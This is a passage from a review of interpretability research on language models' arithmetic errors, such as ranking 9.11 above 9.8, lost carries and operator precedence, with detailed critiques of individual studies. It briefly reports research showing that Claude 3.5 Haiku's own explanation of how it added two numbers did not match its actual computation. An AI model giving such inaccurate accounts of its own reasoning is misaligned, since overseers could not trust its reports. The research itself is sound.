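Sandoval asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three formats. The simple format adds "Answer:" after the question. The Q&A format puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. The chat format uses the model's official template. Sandoval reports error rates of 0% for the simple format, 100% for Q&A and 95% for chat, based on 1,000 runs of each.

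A model that gives opposite answers to the same question in two formats can't simply lack the ability to compare these numbers. But the evidence is much weaker than a thousand runs would normally provide, because Sandoval ran the model at temperature zero. At that setting, the model always outputs its highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. A thousand runs of one prompt therefore amount to one observation, but Sandoval calculated the narrow confidence interval for the later repair, 99.7% to 100%, as if they were a thousand.

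Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. An error rate of 95% is odd for a fixed prompt at temperature zero, and elsewhere the paper gives 100% for the chat format. A comparison with other models lists error rates of 95%, 85% and 25% from ten runs each, but ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. The appendix lists the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the format that works, but the main text reports that it fails every time. Anyone building on the result would first have to establish which prompts produce the error.

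Sandoval used the logit lens to find where the working and failing runs diverge. At layer 25 of 32, the token "9" had a probability of 22% in the simple format and 0.3% in the Q&A format, where the model preferred "both". Sandoval treats "9" as the first token of the correct answer, but 9.8 and 9.11 both start with it. The model does not have to choose between them until it has written "9" and the decimal point, so this measurement shows that the two replies begin differently, but not where the model decides which number is larger.

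### The repair at layer 10

Sandoval tried to repair the error with activation patching, recording activations while Llama answered correctly in the simple format and copying them into a failing run. Copying whole hidden states made the model write gibberish such as "://://php". Copying only the output of the attention heads corrected the answer, but only at layer 10, not at layers 9 or 11. The reverse patch, from the failing format into the working one, made the model give the wrong answer.

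Sandoval concludes that the attention heads in layer 10 cause the error. The patch works in both directions, which supports this conclusion, but the experiment needs more controls.

Sandoval matched tokens between prompts of different lengths by counting from the start. The Q&A format begins with "Q:", so the words of the question come slightly later than in the simple format, and the patch gives some tokens the activations of a different word. This mismatch might explain the gibberish without Sandoval's theory that the two formats use incompatible representations. The paper also describes the successful patch as two different experiments, sometimes copying what the heads output and sometimes copying their attention weights, which determine how much each head takes from each earlier token.

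It is also unclear what the patch transfers. It might be a better way of comparing decimals, or something as simple as "choose the first number". One way to find out would be to record the activations from a working prompt with the numbers in the opposite order. If the patched model then answered 9.11, the patch would be transferring the position of the answer.

Sandoval's test on other numbers is more revealing than the 1,000 repeated runs. It used five pairs, and a model that treats the digits after the decimal point as a whole number would get all five wrong.

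| Pair | Larger number | Larger if the digits after the point are a whole number | Llama's answer in the Q&A format | Repair at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | Wrong | Works |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.7 | 8.12 | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.85 | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.4 | 3.25 | Right | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.9 | 10.11 | Wrong | Fails |

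The error appeared in two of the five pairs, and the patch repaired one of them. Sandoval reports a success rate of 80%, or four pairs out of five, which seems to count the three pairs without the error.

Sandoval suggests that 10.9 and 10.11 behave differently because of how the tokeniser splits two-digit numbers. But Llama's tokeniser has a single token for 10, as it does for 9, so both pairs should split the same way. Both failures involve ".11". With only five pairs this could be chance, but it is what one would expect if something specific to 11, such as the association with September, played a part.

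### Even-numbered heads and SAE features

Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31. Sandoval's most surprising claim is that patching any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads always repairs the answer, but patching seven or fewer of them, or any combination of odd-numbered heads, never does.

There is no obvious reason why this should be true. A head's number is just its place in a list, and the model's arithmetic treats even and odd places alike. In Llama 3.1 8B, heads share some weights in blocks of four, but every block has two even heads and two odd ones. So training would have had to sort the heads by a property that the model's computation doesn't use.

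The account of the experiment is also inconsistent. Sandoval says the test covered every possible combination of heads within each group of 16, with 50 trials of each. That would take about 6.6 million runs, but the paper reports a total of more than 3,000 trials and four to five hours of computing. One figure shows each even head succeeding on its own, but Sandoval writes in the text that a single head never works, and in the introduction that the repair needs all 32 heads.

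Sandoval uses SAE features to explain the threshold of eight heads. In this account, a correct comparison needs five numerical features, and each even head contributes to two or three of them. Any eight heads supply all five features, but seven can guarantee only four. If any eight heads supply a given feature, at most seven of the 16 can lack it, so at most one group of seven is missing it. With five features, at most five groups of seven should fail, but Sandoval reports that all 11,440 do.

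In the rest of the SAE analysis, Sandoval used Llama Scope to compare the 20 most active features at each layer in the working and failing runs. The runs shared 2 of these features at layer 7, 16 at layer 10 and 8 at layer 13. Sandoval interprets this to mean that the model first processes the two formats separately and then brings them together at layer 10, where features for the prompt format overpower features for numbers. For example, a feature labelled as a detector of the Q&A format was about 1.5 times as active in the failing run.

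The runs also share 16 features at layer 31, so the overlap isn't specific to layer 10. It also lacks a baseline, such as the overlap between two formats that both work. The paper places features 25523 and 22441 at layer 10 in one passage and at layer 13 in another, but gives the same ratios between the two runs in both passages. Llama Scope has a separate SAE for each layer, so a feature number from one layer doesn't identify the same feature in another. Sandoval acknowledges that nobody has tested the labels by changing the features. Setting the supposed format detector to zero in the failing run would have been the natural test.

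Sandoval also tried to correct the answer by steering neurons, an approach similar to Monitor's. Steering eight neurons that were more active in the chat format never corrected it, but this is only weak evidence against Meng and colleagues' result, because they had zeroed 500. Sandoval also found that ten neurons active on the tokens of "9.11" had almost the same activations in the simple and chat formats, with differences of at most 0.12. This is a bigger problem for their result, because if neurons like these cause the error by firing on the number, it is hard to see why changing the format would remove it.

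### Is the tokeniser to blame?

A common explanation attributes the error to tokenisation, without referring to the model's neurons. Ni's survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a tokeniser often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". The model then compares the last tokens and treats 9.11 as larger because 11 is larger than 9. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) also attributes the error largely to tokenisation.

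This fits Llama 3.1, which has a token for every number of up to three digits. But according to *Benford's Curse* (2025), Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B give every digit its own token. They split "11" into two tokens, so if a single "11" token were the whole cause, they should not make this mistake.

Qwen2.5 7B ranks 9.11 above 9.8 even though its tokeniser splits the 11 into two separate 1s. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes an answer in which the model writes out its steps. It correctly notes that both numbers start with 9, then compares the decimal parts, .11 and .8. It combines the two 1s into eleven, reasoning that .11 must be greater because "11 is greater than 8".

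That is only one answer, and a model's written steps don't always reflect what it computes. But a single case is enough to show that the error doesn't require a token for 11. Tokenisation may still make the error more likely. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models with single-digit tokens were consistently better at arithmetic.

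### Digits on a circle

How a model stores numbers limits how it can compare them. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, noticed that models' wrong answers often differ from the right one by a single digit. They gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model stored each number as a single quantity with some noise, most wrong answers would be only slightly off. An answer of 633 for a sum of 833 suggests that the model handles each digit separately.

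To test this, they trained probes on the hidden states for whole numbers up to 2,000. Each probe looks for one digit and maps it to a point on a circle:

digit t → (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The ten digits sit around this circle like the hours on a clock, with 9 next to 0. On numbers they had not seen, the probes recovered all the digits 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral 7B, which splits numbers into single digits. A probe for the whole value at once was right less than 1% of the time. Probes for the digits in most other bases stayed below about 20%, so the model seems to represent numbers mainly in base 10.

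Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama uses these circles. Opposite points on the circle are five apart, so moving the code for the tens digit of 375 to the opposite point should turn the number into 325. They made this change while Llama was working out sums such as 375 + 0. Llama gave the exact number intended 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. About half of its answers were close to the intended one. So the circles influence the answer, but Llama probably has other sources for the same information, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

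The experiments used only whole numbers, but the result suggests how a model could get 9.11 wrong. To compare 11 and 8 as whole numbers, we align them on the right and compare the tens digits first, 1 and 0, so 11 is larger. After a decimal point, the same digits align on the left, so we compare 1 and 8 first, and 9.8 is larger. In Llama, the "11" in 9.11 is the same token as the whole number 11. If the model also encodes it the same way, the tenths digit of 9.11 is stored as a tens digit and the tenths digit of 9.8 as a units digit, and later layers have to realign them. Without that realignment, the model will output that 9.11 is larger.

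However, digits can't be all that a model stores. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on comparing quantities with units, such as lengths. All seven became gradually less accurate as the two quantities got closer, as one would expect from a noisy sense of size. Levy and Geva saw no such pattern when Llama 3 8B compared whole numbers that differ in one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units digit differed and 92% when the hundreds digit did, although a difference in the hundreds is far larger.

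### Readable in the model, wrong in the answer

A model's internal estimate of a number's size may be too noisy to tell whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes to read the logarithm of a number from a model's hidden state. For Mistral 7B, the typical error was about 2.3% on simple synthetic questions. When they used the probes to compare two numbers whose base-2 logarithms differed by less than 0.2, the results were no better than chance. For 9.8 and 9.11, the difference is about 0.1. If the same holds for decimals this small, a model would have to use the digits to get the pair right. Noise alone doesn't explain the error, though, because a model that guesses should pick 9.8 about half the time.

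The paper's main experiment tests comparisons in mixed notation, such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 50% to 70% of these questions correctly after seeing one example. A linear classifier trained on their hidden states at the end of the question picked the larger number 93% to 99% of the time. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 55%, while the classifier trained on its hidden states scored 95%.

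The title is a fair summary of these numbers, but the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 8,000 labelled pairs while the model was given one example. Llama 2 7B always answered with the number in the same position as the answer in the example, regardless of the values. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in the example, its answers switched position too. All the models did better when shown up to five examples. After fine-tuning on the same 8,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B reached 96%, slightly above its probe.

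The probe may also be doing the comparison itself, by subtracting one stored size from the other. Yuchi and colleagues found evidence against this in four of the seven models, where the classifier did much better on close pairs than a probe trained to estimate the ratio of the two numbers. Those four models have probably done the comparison themselves.

They also trained the models and the probe together to see whether a clearer internal comparison would lead to better answers. Average accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 91.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, though Llama 3.1 8B did about half a point worse. They did not change any hidden states while a model was answering, so it is still unclear how the models use the comparison that the probe reads.

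The result doesn't apply directly to 9.11, because Yuchi and colleagues found that the models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy, and 9.8 and 9.11 are in the same notation. That accuracy can be consistent with the 55% that Meng and colleagues measured. Yuchi and colleagues built their dataset from numbers of two to nine digits, and if they drew the same-notation pairs in a similar way, few of them would depend on the digits after a decimal point. The failure on mixed notation still shows that a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model can hold the information it needs and answer wrongly, as Sandoval's prompt formats also suggest.

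### A comparison traced step by step

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how a model compares numbers successfully. They asked Qwen2.5 7B for the maximum of two two-digit numbers, a task on which it answered every possible pair correctly. In simplified form, the model does the following:

1. By layer 13, it has stored each number's size along a single direction in the hidden state at that number's last digit.
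2. In layer 14, attention head 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second, where the model adds the two together.
3. Six MLP neurons in layer 14 respond to particular ranges of numbers, and some of them compare the two numbers within a range.
4. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results into a single signal for which number is larger.

After the addition, the hidden state contains

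x = v₁·f₁(y₁) + v₂·f₂(y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, f₁ and f₂ are functions that track their sizes, and v₁ and v₂ are two nearly perpendicular directions. The sum therefore keeps both sizes readable. As in earlier work, the hidden states for different numbers lie along a curve, but the comparison mostly needs only one straight direction for each number.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this with patching. For instance, they ran the model on 60 and 10 and copied activations into a run on 3 and 10. The model then answered 3, because the patch carried over the information that the first number was larger, but not the number 60 itself. Patching the single direction for the first number's size changed the answer in the predicted way in 94% of held-out cases. Patching the two directions had much less effect when they held the 12 neurons at their original values. They say the mechanism is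 sufficient to control the answer, but the model may also have other ways of reaching it.

This is the same model that wrote that 11 is greater than 8. It has a reliable mechanism for comparing whole numbers, and the simplest explanation for its mistake is that it correctly compares 11 and 8 instead of 9.11 and 9.8. Hindupur and colleagues have not shown this, because they used only whole numbers of equal length. One could test it directly with their method by reading off the size that the model has stored at the end of "9.11" and checking whether it is just over 9 or closer to 11.

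### What most likely goes wrong

The whole-number reading explains more of the evidence than its rivals do. It matches Qwen's written steps, and it could arise from digit codes that the model learned for whole numbers. It also explains the Bible-verse neurons, because a verse number is a whole number after a punctuation mark. On this view, Meng and colleagues found neurons that help the model read "9.11" as two whole numbers, and the Bible is where that pattern is most common in the text that activates them. This combines two of their explanations, that the model reads the numbers as chapter and verse and that the neurons have several roles. Distraction remains possible because nobody has published the matched control that would rule it out.

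Llama doesn't always read decimals this way. It got three of Sandoval's five trap pairs right in the format that failed on 9.11. The two readings probably compete, and small things such as the prompt or the particular digits determine which one wins. If so, repairs at quite different places could all succeed on 9.11, because weakening the wrong reading a little would be enough. A successful repair would then be poor evidence that the diagnosis behind it was right.

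The evidence that the best current models still make this error is weaker than the literature implies. Ni writes that state-of-the-art models frequently rank 9.11 above 9.9, but gives no result for that pair. The survey does test GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on comparing decimals of increasing length, though all three have since had successors. Claude stayed above 90% accuracy on much longer decimals than the other two. Ni takes this as a sign that tokenisers matter, but the three models differ in many other ways. The demonstrations of the 9.11 error described above all come from open models released in 2024 or earlier, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

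## Errors in carrying and in the order of operations

To add 358 and 267 on paper, we start at the right. 8 + 7 is 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. Then 5 + 6 + 1 is 12, so we write 2 and carry 1 again, and 3 + 2 + 1 is 6. The answer is 625. Forgetting the first carry gives 615, and forgetting the second gives 525.

A language model that answers 615 seems to have made the same slip, but it writes its answer from left to right. A model with one token per digit must choose the 6 before it writes the digits to the right, where carries come from. Llama 3.1 8B has a single token for 625, so it must get all three digits right at once. Researchers have to know how a model adds before they can tell whether a wrong sum comes from a lost carry.

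### Adding by rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with no room for written steps. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

In all three models, the hidden state at a number a is close to a weighted combination of nine quantities:

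a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity grows steadily with a, while each cosine and sine pair completes a circle every time a increases by T. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a generalised helix because a point that circles while moving forward traces a helix. The circle with T = 10 gives the last digit, much like the digit codes that Levy and Geva found. The circle with T = 2 separates odd and even numbers, and the circle with T = 100 gives the position within a hundred.

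On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. For 36 + 59, the sum on the T = 10 circle is 0.6 of a turn plus 0.9 of a turn, or 1.5 turns, which ends at the position for 5. On the T = 100 circle, 0.36 of a turn plus 0.59 of a turn ends at 0.95, the position for 95. Neither sum requires carrying a 1, because a full turn doesn't change the position on the T = 10 circle, and the T = 100 circle represents each number without splitting it into digits.

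Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on tiny networks. In GPT-J it runs as follows:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

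They tested the helix with a variant of activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, then patched in the hidden state that the helix predicts for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real hidden state and only 3.09 for the state predicted by a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

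The third step is the least certain. The MLPs could combine the angles with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that computation. The evidence for a helix of a + b is also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. That model may use other methods too.

### Rough size and last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, computes 36 + 59. The resulting attribution graph, a network of features whose links show estimated influence, has two parallel paths.

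One path works with approximate sizes. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works with last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The answer has to be near 92 and end in 5, so it is 95.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Claude also uses it outside explicit sums. For example, it is active when Claude predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

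When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, so the explanation doesn't match the computation. The researchers think Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's own explanation of a wrong sum is therefore poor evidence that it lost a carry.

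### An error of ten without a lost carry

With two paths like these, a model could make an error that looks like a lost carry without carrying at all. Suppose the rough path put 36 + 59 near 88 instead of 92. The closest number that ends in 5 is then 85, which is also what we get on paper if we forget the carry. An estimate near 101 would lead to 105.

The Anthropic researchers traced a correct sum, so this is only a possibility for Claude. But Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. An answer of 75 for 47 + 38 would belong to the first group, and the obvious diagnosis would be a lost carry.

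A model can lose a carry only if there is one, so if lost carries explain the answers that are 10 too low, the last digits in those problems should add up to 10 or more especially often. A chi-squared test found no significant difference from the other cases. Kantamneni and Tegmark say this falsifies the carry explanation, which is a little strong for a non-significant result. Still, GPT-J gave roughly a thousand wrong numbers, so the test should have detected a difference if lost carries had caused most of the low answers.

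"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" suggests that GPT-J's errors arise in the last stage of addition, where the model converts the helix representing the sum into scores for the possible answers. These scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score well. The scores also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why GPT-J's answers are more often 10 too low than 10 too high.

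Errors of exactly ten also fit Levy and Geva's evidence that models handle each digit separately. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues identified different groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They concluded that sums with a carry use the same mechanisms as sums without one.

### Carries close to the threshold

Lost carries look much more like a real source of error in a model that writes one digit at a time. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped the model at its first wrong digit, so no earlier mistake could have caused the error.

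Each column has a raw sum r, an incoming carry c and a correct digit s, which is the last digit of r + c. In the tens column of 358 + 267, r is 11, c is 1 and s is 2. The carry the model uses is hidden, so Wen and colleagues infer it from the output, assuming the model gets r right. If the model writes 1 instead of 2, its carry must have been one too low, and if it writes 3, one too high.

By this rule, every digit that is off by one counts as a carry error, which covers 657 of the 705 errors sorted by type (93.19%). If the model picked wrong digits at random, only about two in nine would be off by one.

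The assumption about r is fairly well supported. A probe recovered the raw sum from the final hidden state with 89.35% accuracy on a test set where the model got half of the digits wrong. Wen and colleagues don't report the probe's accuracy on the wrong digits alone. If all the probe's mistakes were on those digits, it would have failed on about a fifth of them, so some off-by-one digits may come from incorrect column sums.

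To explain which carries fail, they define a carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the raw sum of the next column to the right, r₂ the one after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the true carry. For the hundreds digit of 358 + 267, Φ is 11/10 + 15/100 = 1.25, so the carry is 1.

Their theory is that the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds the estimate down. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of a carry error is

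P = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Errors should therefore be common when Φ is near a whole number and rare halfway between.

For Qwen3 4B the best fit is σ ≈ 0.05. Short sums of two numbers may well be less noisy, but this value illustrates what the theory implies. In 358 + 267, the carry into the hundreds has Φ = 1.25, five standard deviations above the threshold, so 525 should almost never occur. The carry into the tens has Φ = 1.5, the safest possible value, so 615 should be even rarer. If we replace 267 with 247, the tens column adds up to 9 and Φ for the hundreds falls to 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05. The model should then write 505 instead of 605 about 16% of the time. If a model often answered 525 or 615 to the original sum, the cause would probably be something other than this noise.

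The fitted curve explains 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors across values of Φ (R² = 0.80). It also fits Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, with R² around 0.7. The noise grows with the number of addends, from 0.05 for three to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five.

This is good evidence about where errors occur, but the evidence that the model represents Φ internally and rounds it is weaker. Wen and colleagues found that the final hidden states form clusters by output digit, that each cluster splits by carry, and that off-by-one errors lie between neighbouring clusters. They then steered individual states from a cluster of 4s towards a cluster of 5s whose carry was one higher. A correct 4 needed a push of about 0.5 to become a 5, while a 4 that should have been a 5 needed only 0.3.

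But the researchers made this change in the last layer, just before the model computes its scores. There, moving along any line from the 4s to the 5s will raise the score of 5, even if the line has nothing to do with carrying. The plotted test also covers only four example states. It would be more convincing to make the same change in an earlier layer and check whether the digits change as they would with a different carry.

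### Correcting the carry

Wen and colleagues also used the theory to correct answers. One probe decodes the raw sum and another estimates Φ. The method keeps the model's digit if it fits the raw sum plus any carry within 0.1 of the estimated Φ. Otherwise, it replaces the digit with the one that the two probes imply.

This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%, and the share of completely correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. The gain is weak evidence about carrying, though, because a single probe that predicts the right digit directly did almost as well, with 89.13% of digits and 30.0% of answers correct. The method fixed 96 of the 657 off-by-one errors (15%) and 12 of the 48 other errors (25%). If it worked by repairing carries, it should have fixed a larger share of the off-by-one errors than of the others.

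A further experiment supports the theory more directly. Wen and colleagues replaced the output of one probe at a time with the true value, allowing no tolerance around Φ. With both probes, 86.7% of the digits were right. Supplying the true raw sum raised this to 90.5%, and supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0%. So the carry is harder to recover from the hidden state than the raw sum. Part of the difficulty may lie in the probe, since a classifier trained to read the carry directly was right 96.84% of the time, compared with 92.08% for rounding down the estimate of Φ.

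### Larger models and multiplication

Much larger models also make errors on carries near the threshold. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. They define a close carry error as a carry that the model adds when a column comes to 9, or omits when it comes to 10. Such columns have a Φ between 0.9 and 1.1, where the noise theory predicts errors. For example, answering 505 to 358 + 247 is a close carry error, but answering 525 to 358 + 267 is not, because the tens column comes to 12.

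Close carries and misaligned numbers together accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misaligned sum, the model shifts the digits of one number, for instance by adding 3580 and 267 instead of 358 and 267. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, but most of GPT-5's and Gemini's were misalignments, so even in models of this scale, a wrong sum alone isn't evidence of a carrying error.

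Bie and colleagues found that close carries fail largely independently. If each one fails with probability p, a sum with n of them is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, a model that fails on 2% of close carries would correctly answer about 74% of sums with 15 of them. They studied only the answers, and all three models now have successors. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code removed most of its errors.

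The noise theory does not extend to multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested small models on 16,991 products and fitted the same curve to the two-digit problems for Qwen3.5 2B. R² was −1.74, so a flat line would have fitted better, possibly because carries are much larger in multiplication. The carry potential can reach 17 in 99 × 99 but stays below 3 for a sum of three numbers.

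In the tens column, 92.7% of Qwen3.5 2B's wrong digits had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even), compared with about 44% by chance. A lost carry changes a digit by one, which always changes its parity, so lost carries can explain very few of these errors.

The helix may explain these errors. A digit's parity and its remainder after division by 5 are enough to identify it. If the calculation preserves the T = 2 circle but not the T = 5 circle, the model will write a wrong digit with the correct parity. Bolton and colleagues suggest a periodic code of this sort, but they haven't looked for it in the activations. The error pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, though the last two got less than 30% of the products right.

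### Which operation comes first

A model that can add and multiply correctly can still get 3 + 4 × 5 wrong if it works from left to right, which gives 35. Multiplication comes first, so the correct answer is 23.

Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, looked for this ordering in Llama 3.2 3B. They wrote 8,547 expressions with three single-digit numbers and two operations, some with brackets. The model answered 4,401 (51%) correctly, and they analysed only those.

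They used the logit lens to look for the intermediate result, such as the 20 in 3 + 4 × 5. It was the top-scoring token at some point between layers 16 and 27 in 2,799 of the correct answers, or 63.6%. Each time, it reached the top only after an MLP had added its output. For the remaining 36.4%, the model may store the intermediate result in a form that the lens doesn't reveal, or may reach the answer without it.

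They also trained a probe to read the intermediate result, and it did well from the first layer onwards. This doesn't establish that the model had multiplied the digits that early, because a probe could score well by reading the two digits alone. For two digits chosen at random from 1 to 9, a weighted sum of the digits accounts for 88% of the variation in their product.

The most interesting experiment is what they call a partial embedding swap, which works like this:

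1. Take the hidden states at the plus sign and the multiplication sign in layer 0.
2. Swap a single one of their dimensions and measure how much the score of the wrong-order answer, 35, goes up.
3. Repeat this for every dimension and rank them by their effect.
4. Swap the top-ranked dimensions together, adding one at a time, until 35 overtakes 23.

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues illustrate the method with 3 + 4 × 5, but their published results are for 2 + 3 × 3, where the wrong order gives 15 instead of 11, and 4 + 8 ÷ 4, where it gives 3 instead of 6. They write that they changed the top answer in multiple instances, but they don't say how many they tried.

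Exchanging the two signs completely would turn the expression into 3 × 4 + 5, which is 17. To reach 35, the model must keep both operations in place and change only their order, so a successful swap suggests that some dimensions carry information about order. But the method selects dimensions because they raise the score of 35 in that one expression, and with about 3,000 dimensions to choose from, a similar search might also push the model to 36. It would help to search for dimensions that produce an arbitrary wrong answer, and to apply the dimensions found on one expression to others.

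The study leaves out all 4,146 wrong answers, so it shows where errors in the order of operations could arise, but not where they do. Some of those answers may be wrong for reasons unrelated to order. If the model answers 35 to 3 + 4 × 5, and the logit lens shows a 7 in an intermediate layer, the model probably added first. If it answers 24 and the lens shows a 20 or a 21, it used the right order but made an arithmetic mistake. The wrong answers could be sorted this way without a new method.

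A model might also fail by stopping at an intermediate result. A Transformer Circuits Thread article traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 27 to (4 + 5) * 3. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9 by default, but features that respond to the type of expression lead later features to use the 9 as an intermediate step. If the expression-type features were too weak, Claude might add correctly but answer 9 without multiplying by 3.

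### When faulty components outvote sound ones

A model may also contain support for both the right and the wrong answer, and output whichever has the stronger support. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) argues this for a simpler task, closing brackets in computer code. A line such as `print(str(str(358` needs three closing brackets, and the models have separate tokens for one, two, three and four of them. All seven models in the study, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, could close one or two brackets, but the GPT-2 models never succeeded with four.

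Rai and colleagues applied the logit lens to each attention head and neuron to see which token it promotes. They call a mechanism sound if its component promotes the right token at least 70% of the time on more than one of the four bracket counts. Such components are rare. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama 7B, 27 reached 70% on one bracket count, six on two, and one on all four. That last head, in layer 30, was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%.

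Most of the other components raise the scores of the right token and wrong ones together. One neuron in CodeLlama, for example, can't raise the score of the token for four brackets without also raising the score of the token for three. Rai and colleagues argue that errors occur when these noisy contributions outweigh the sound ones.

In a made-up example, one sound head adds 2 to the right token's lead over a wrong one, and four faulty components each subtract 0.6. The lead is then 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the model gets the answer wrong. Multiplying the sound head's output by 1.5 raises the lead to 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, and the model gets it right.

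To some extent this has to be true. If a token's score is the sum of contributions from the model's components, and one head favours the right token in a run that fails, the other components must have outweighed it. The more informative finding is that a few heads favour the right token reliably enough for researchers to identify them in advance, using examples other than the ones they want to fix.

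Their method, RASteer, does this in three steps:

1. Rank the components by how many of the four bracket counts they get right at least 70% of the time.
2. Break ties with an F1 score, which rewards a component for raising the right token and penalises it for raising wrong ones.
3. Multiply the outputs of the top-ranked components by a constant between 1.1 and 2, tuned on separate examples.

Strengthening ten attention heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on three and four brackets. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% for every number of brackets, except GPT-2 Small on four. Strengthening neurons instead had little effect, especially in the smaller models.

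Rai and colleagues also checked for side effects on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When they strengthened 20 heads, CodeLlama solved one fewer problem, Pythia-6.9B solved one more, and Llama 2 7B solved nine more.

However, the repair's success doesn't identify a single cause. In Pythia-6.9B, two sets of four heads with no head in common each raised accuracy on four brackets to about 100%, so either set alone would have looked like the source of the problem.

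They then tried RASteer on arithmetic with numbers up to 500, strengthening 30 heads in each model.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 17.5 → 17.5 | 19.7 → 23.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 25.4 → 31.7 | 0.0 → 2.5 | 14.4 → 34.7 | 19.9 → 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.3 → 84.3 | 87.9 → 88.0 | 74.1 → 80.1 | 78.2 → 79.9 |

The abstract's gain of "up to around 20%" is Pythia's improvement of 20 percentage points in multiplication. Half of the twelve gains are 2 points or less, and GPT-2 XL improved only in division. Its addition score stayed at zero, perhaps because the model has no reliable attention head for addition to strengthen.

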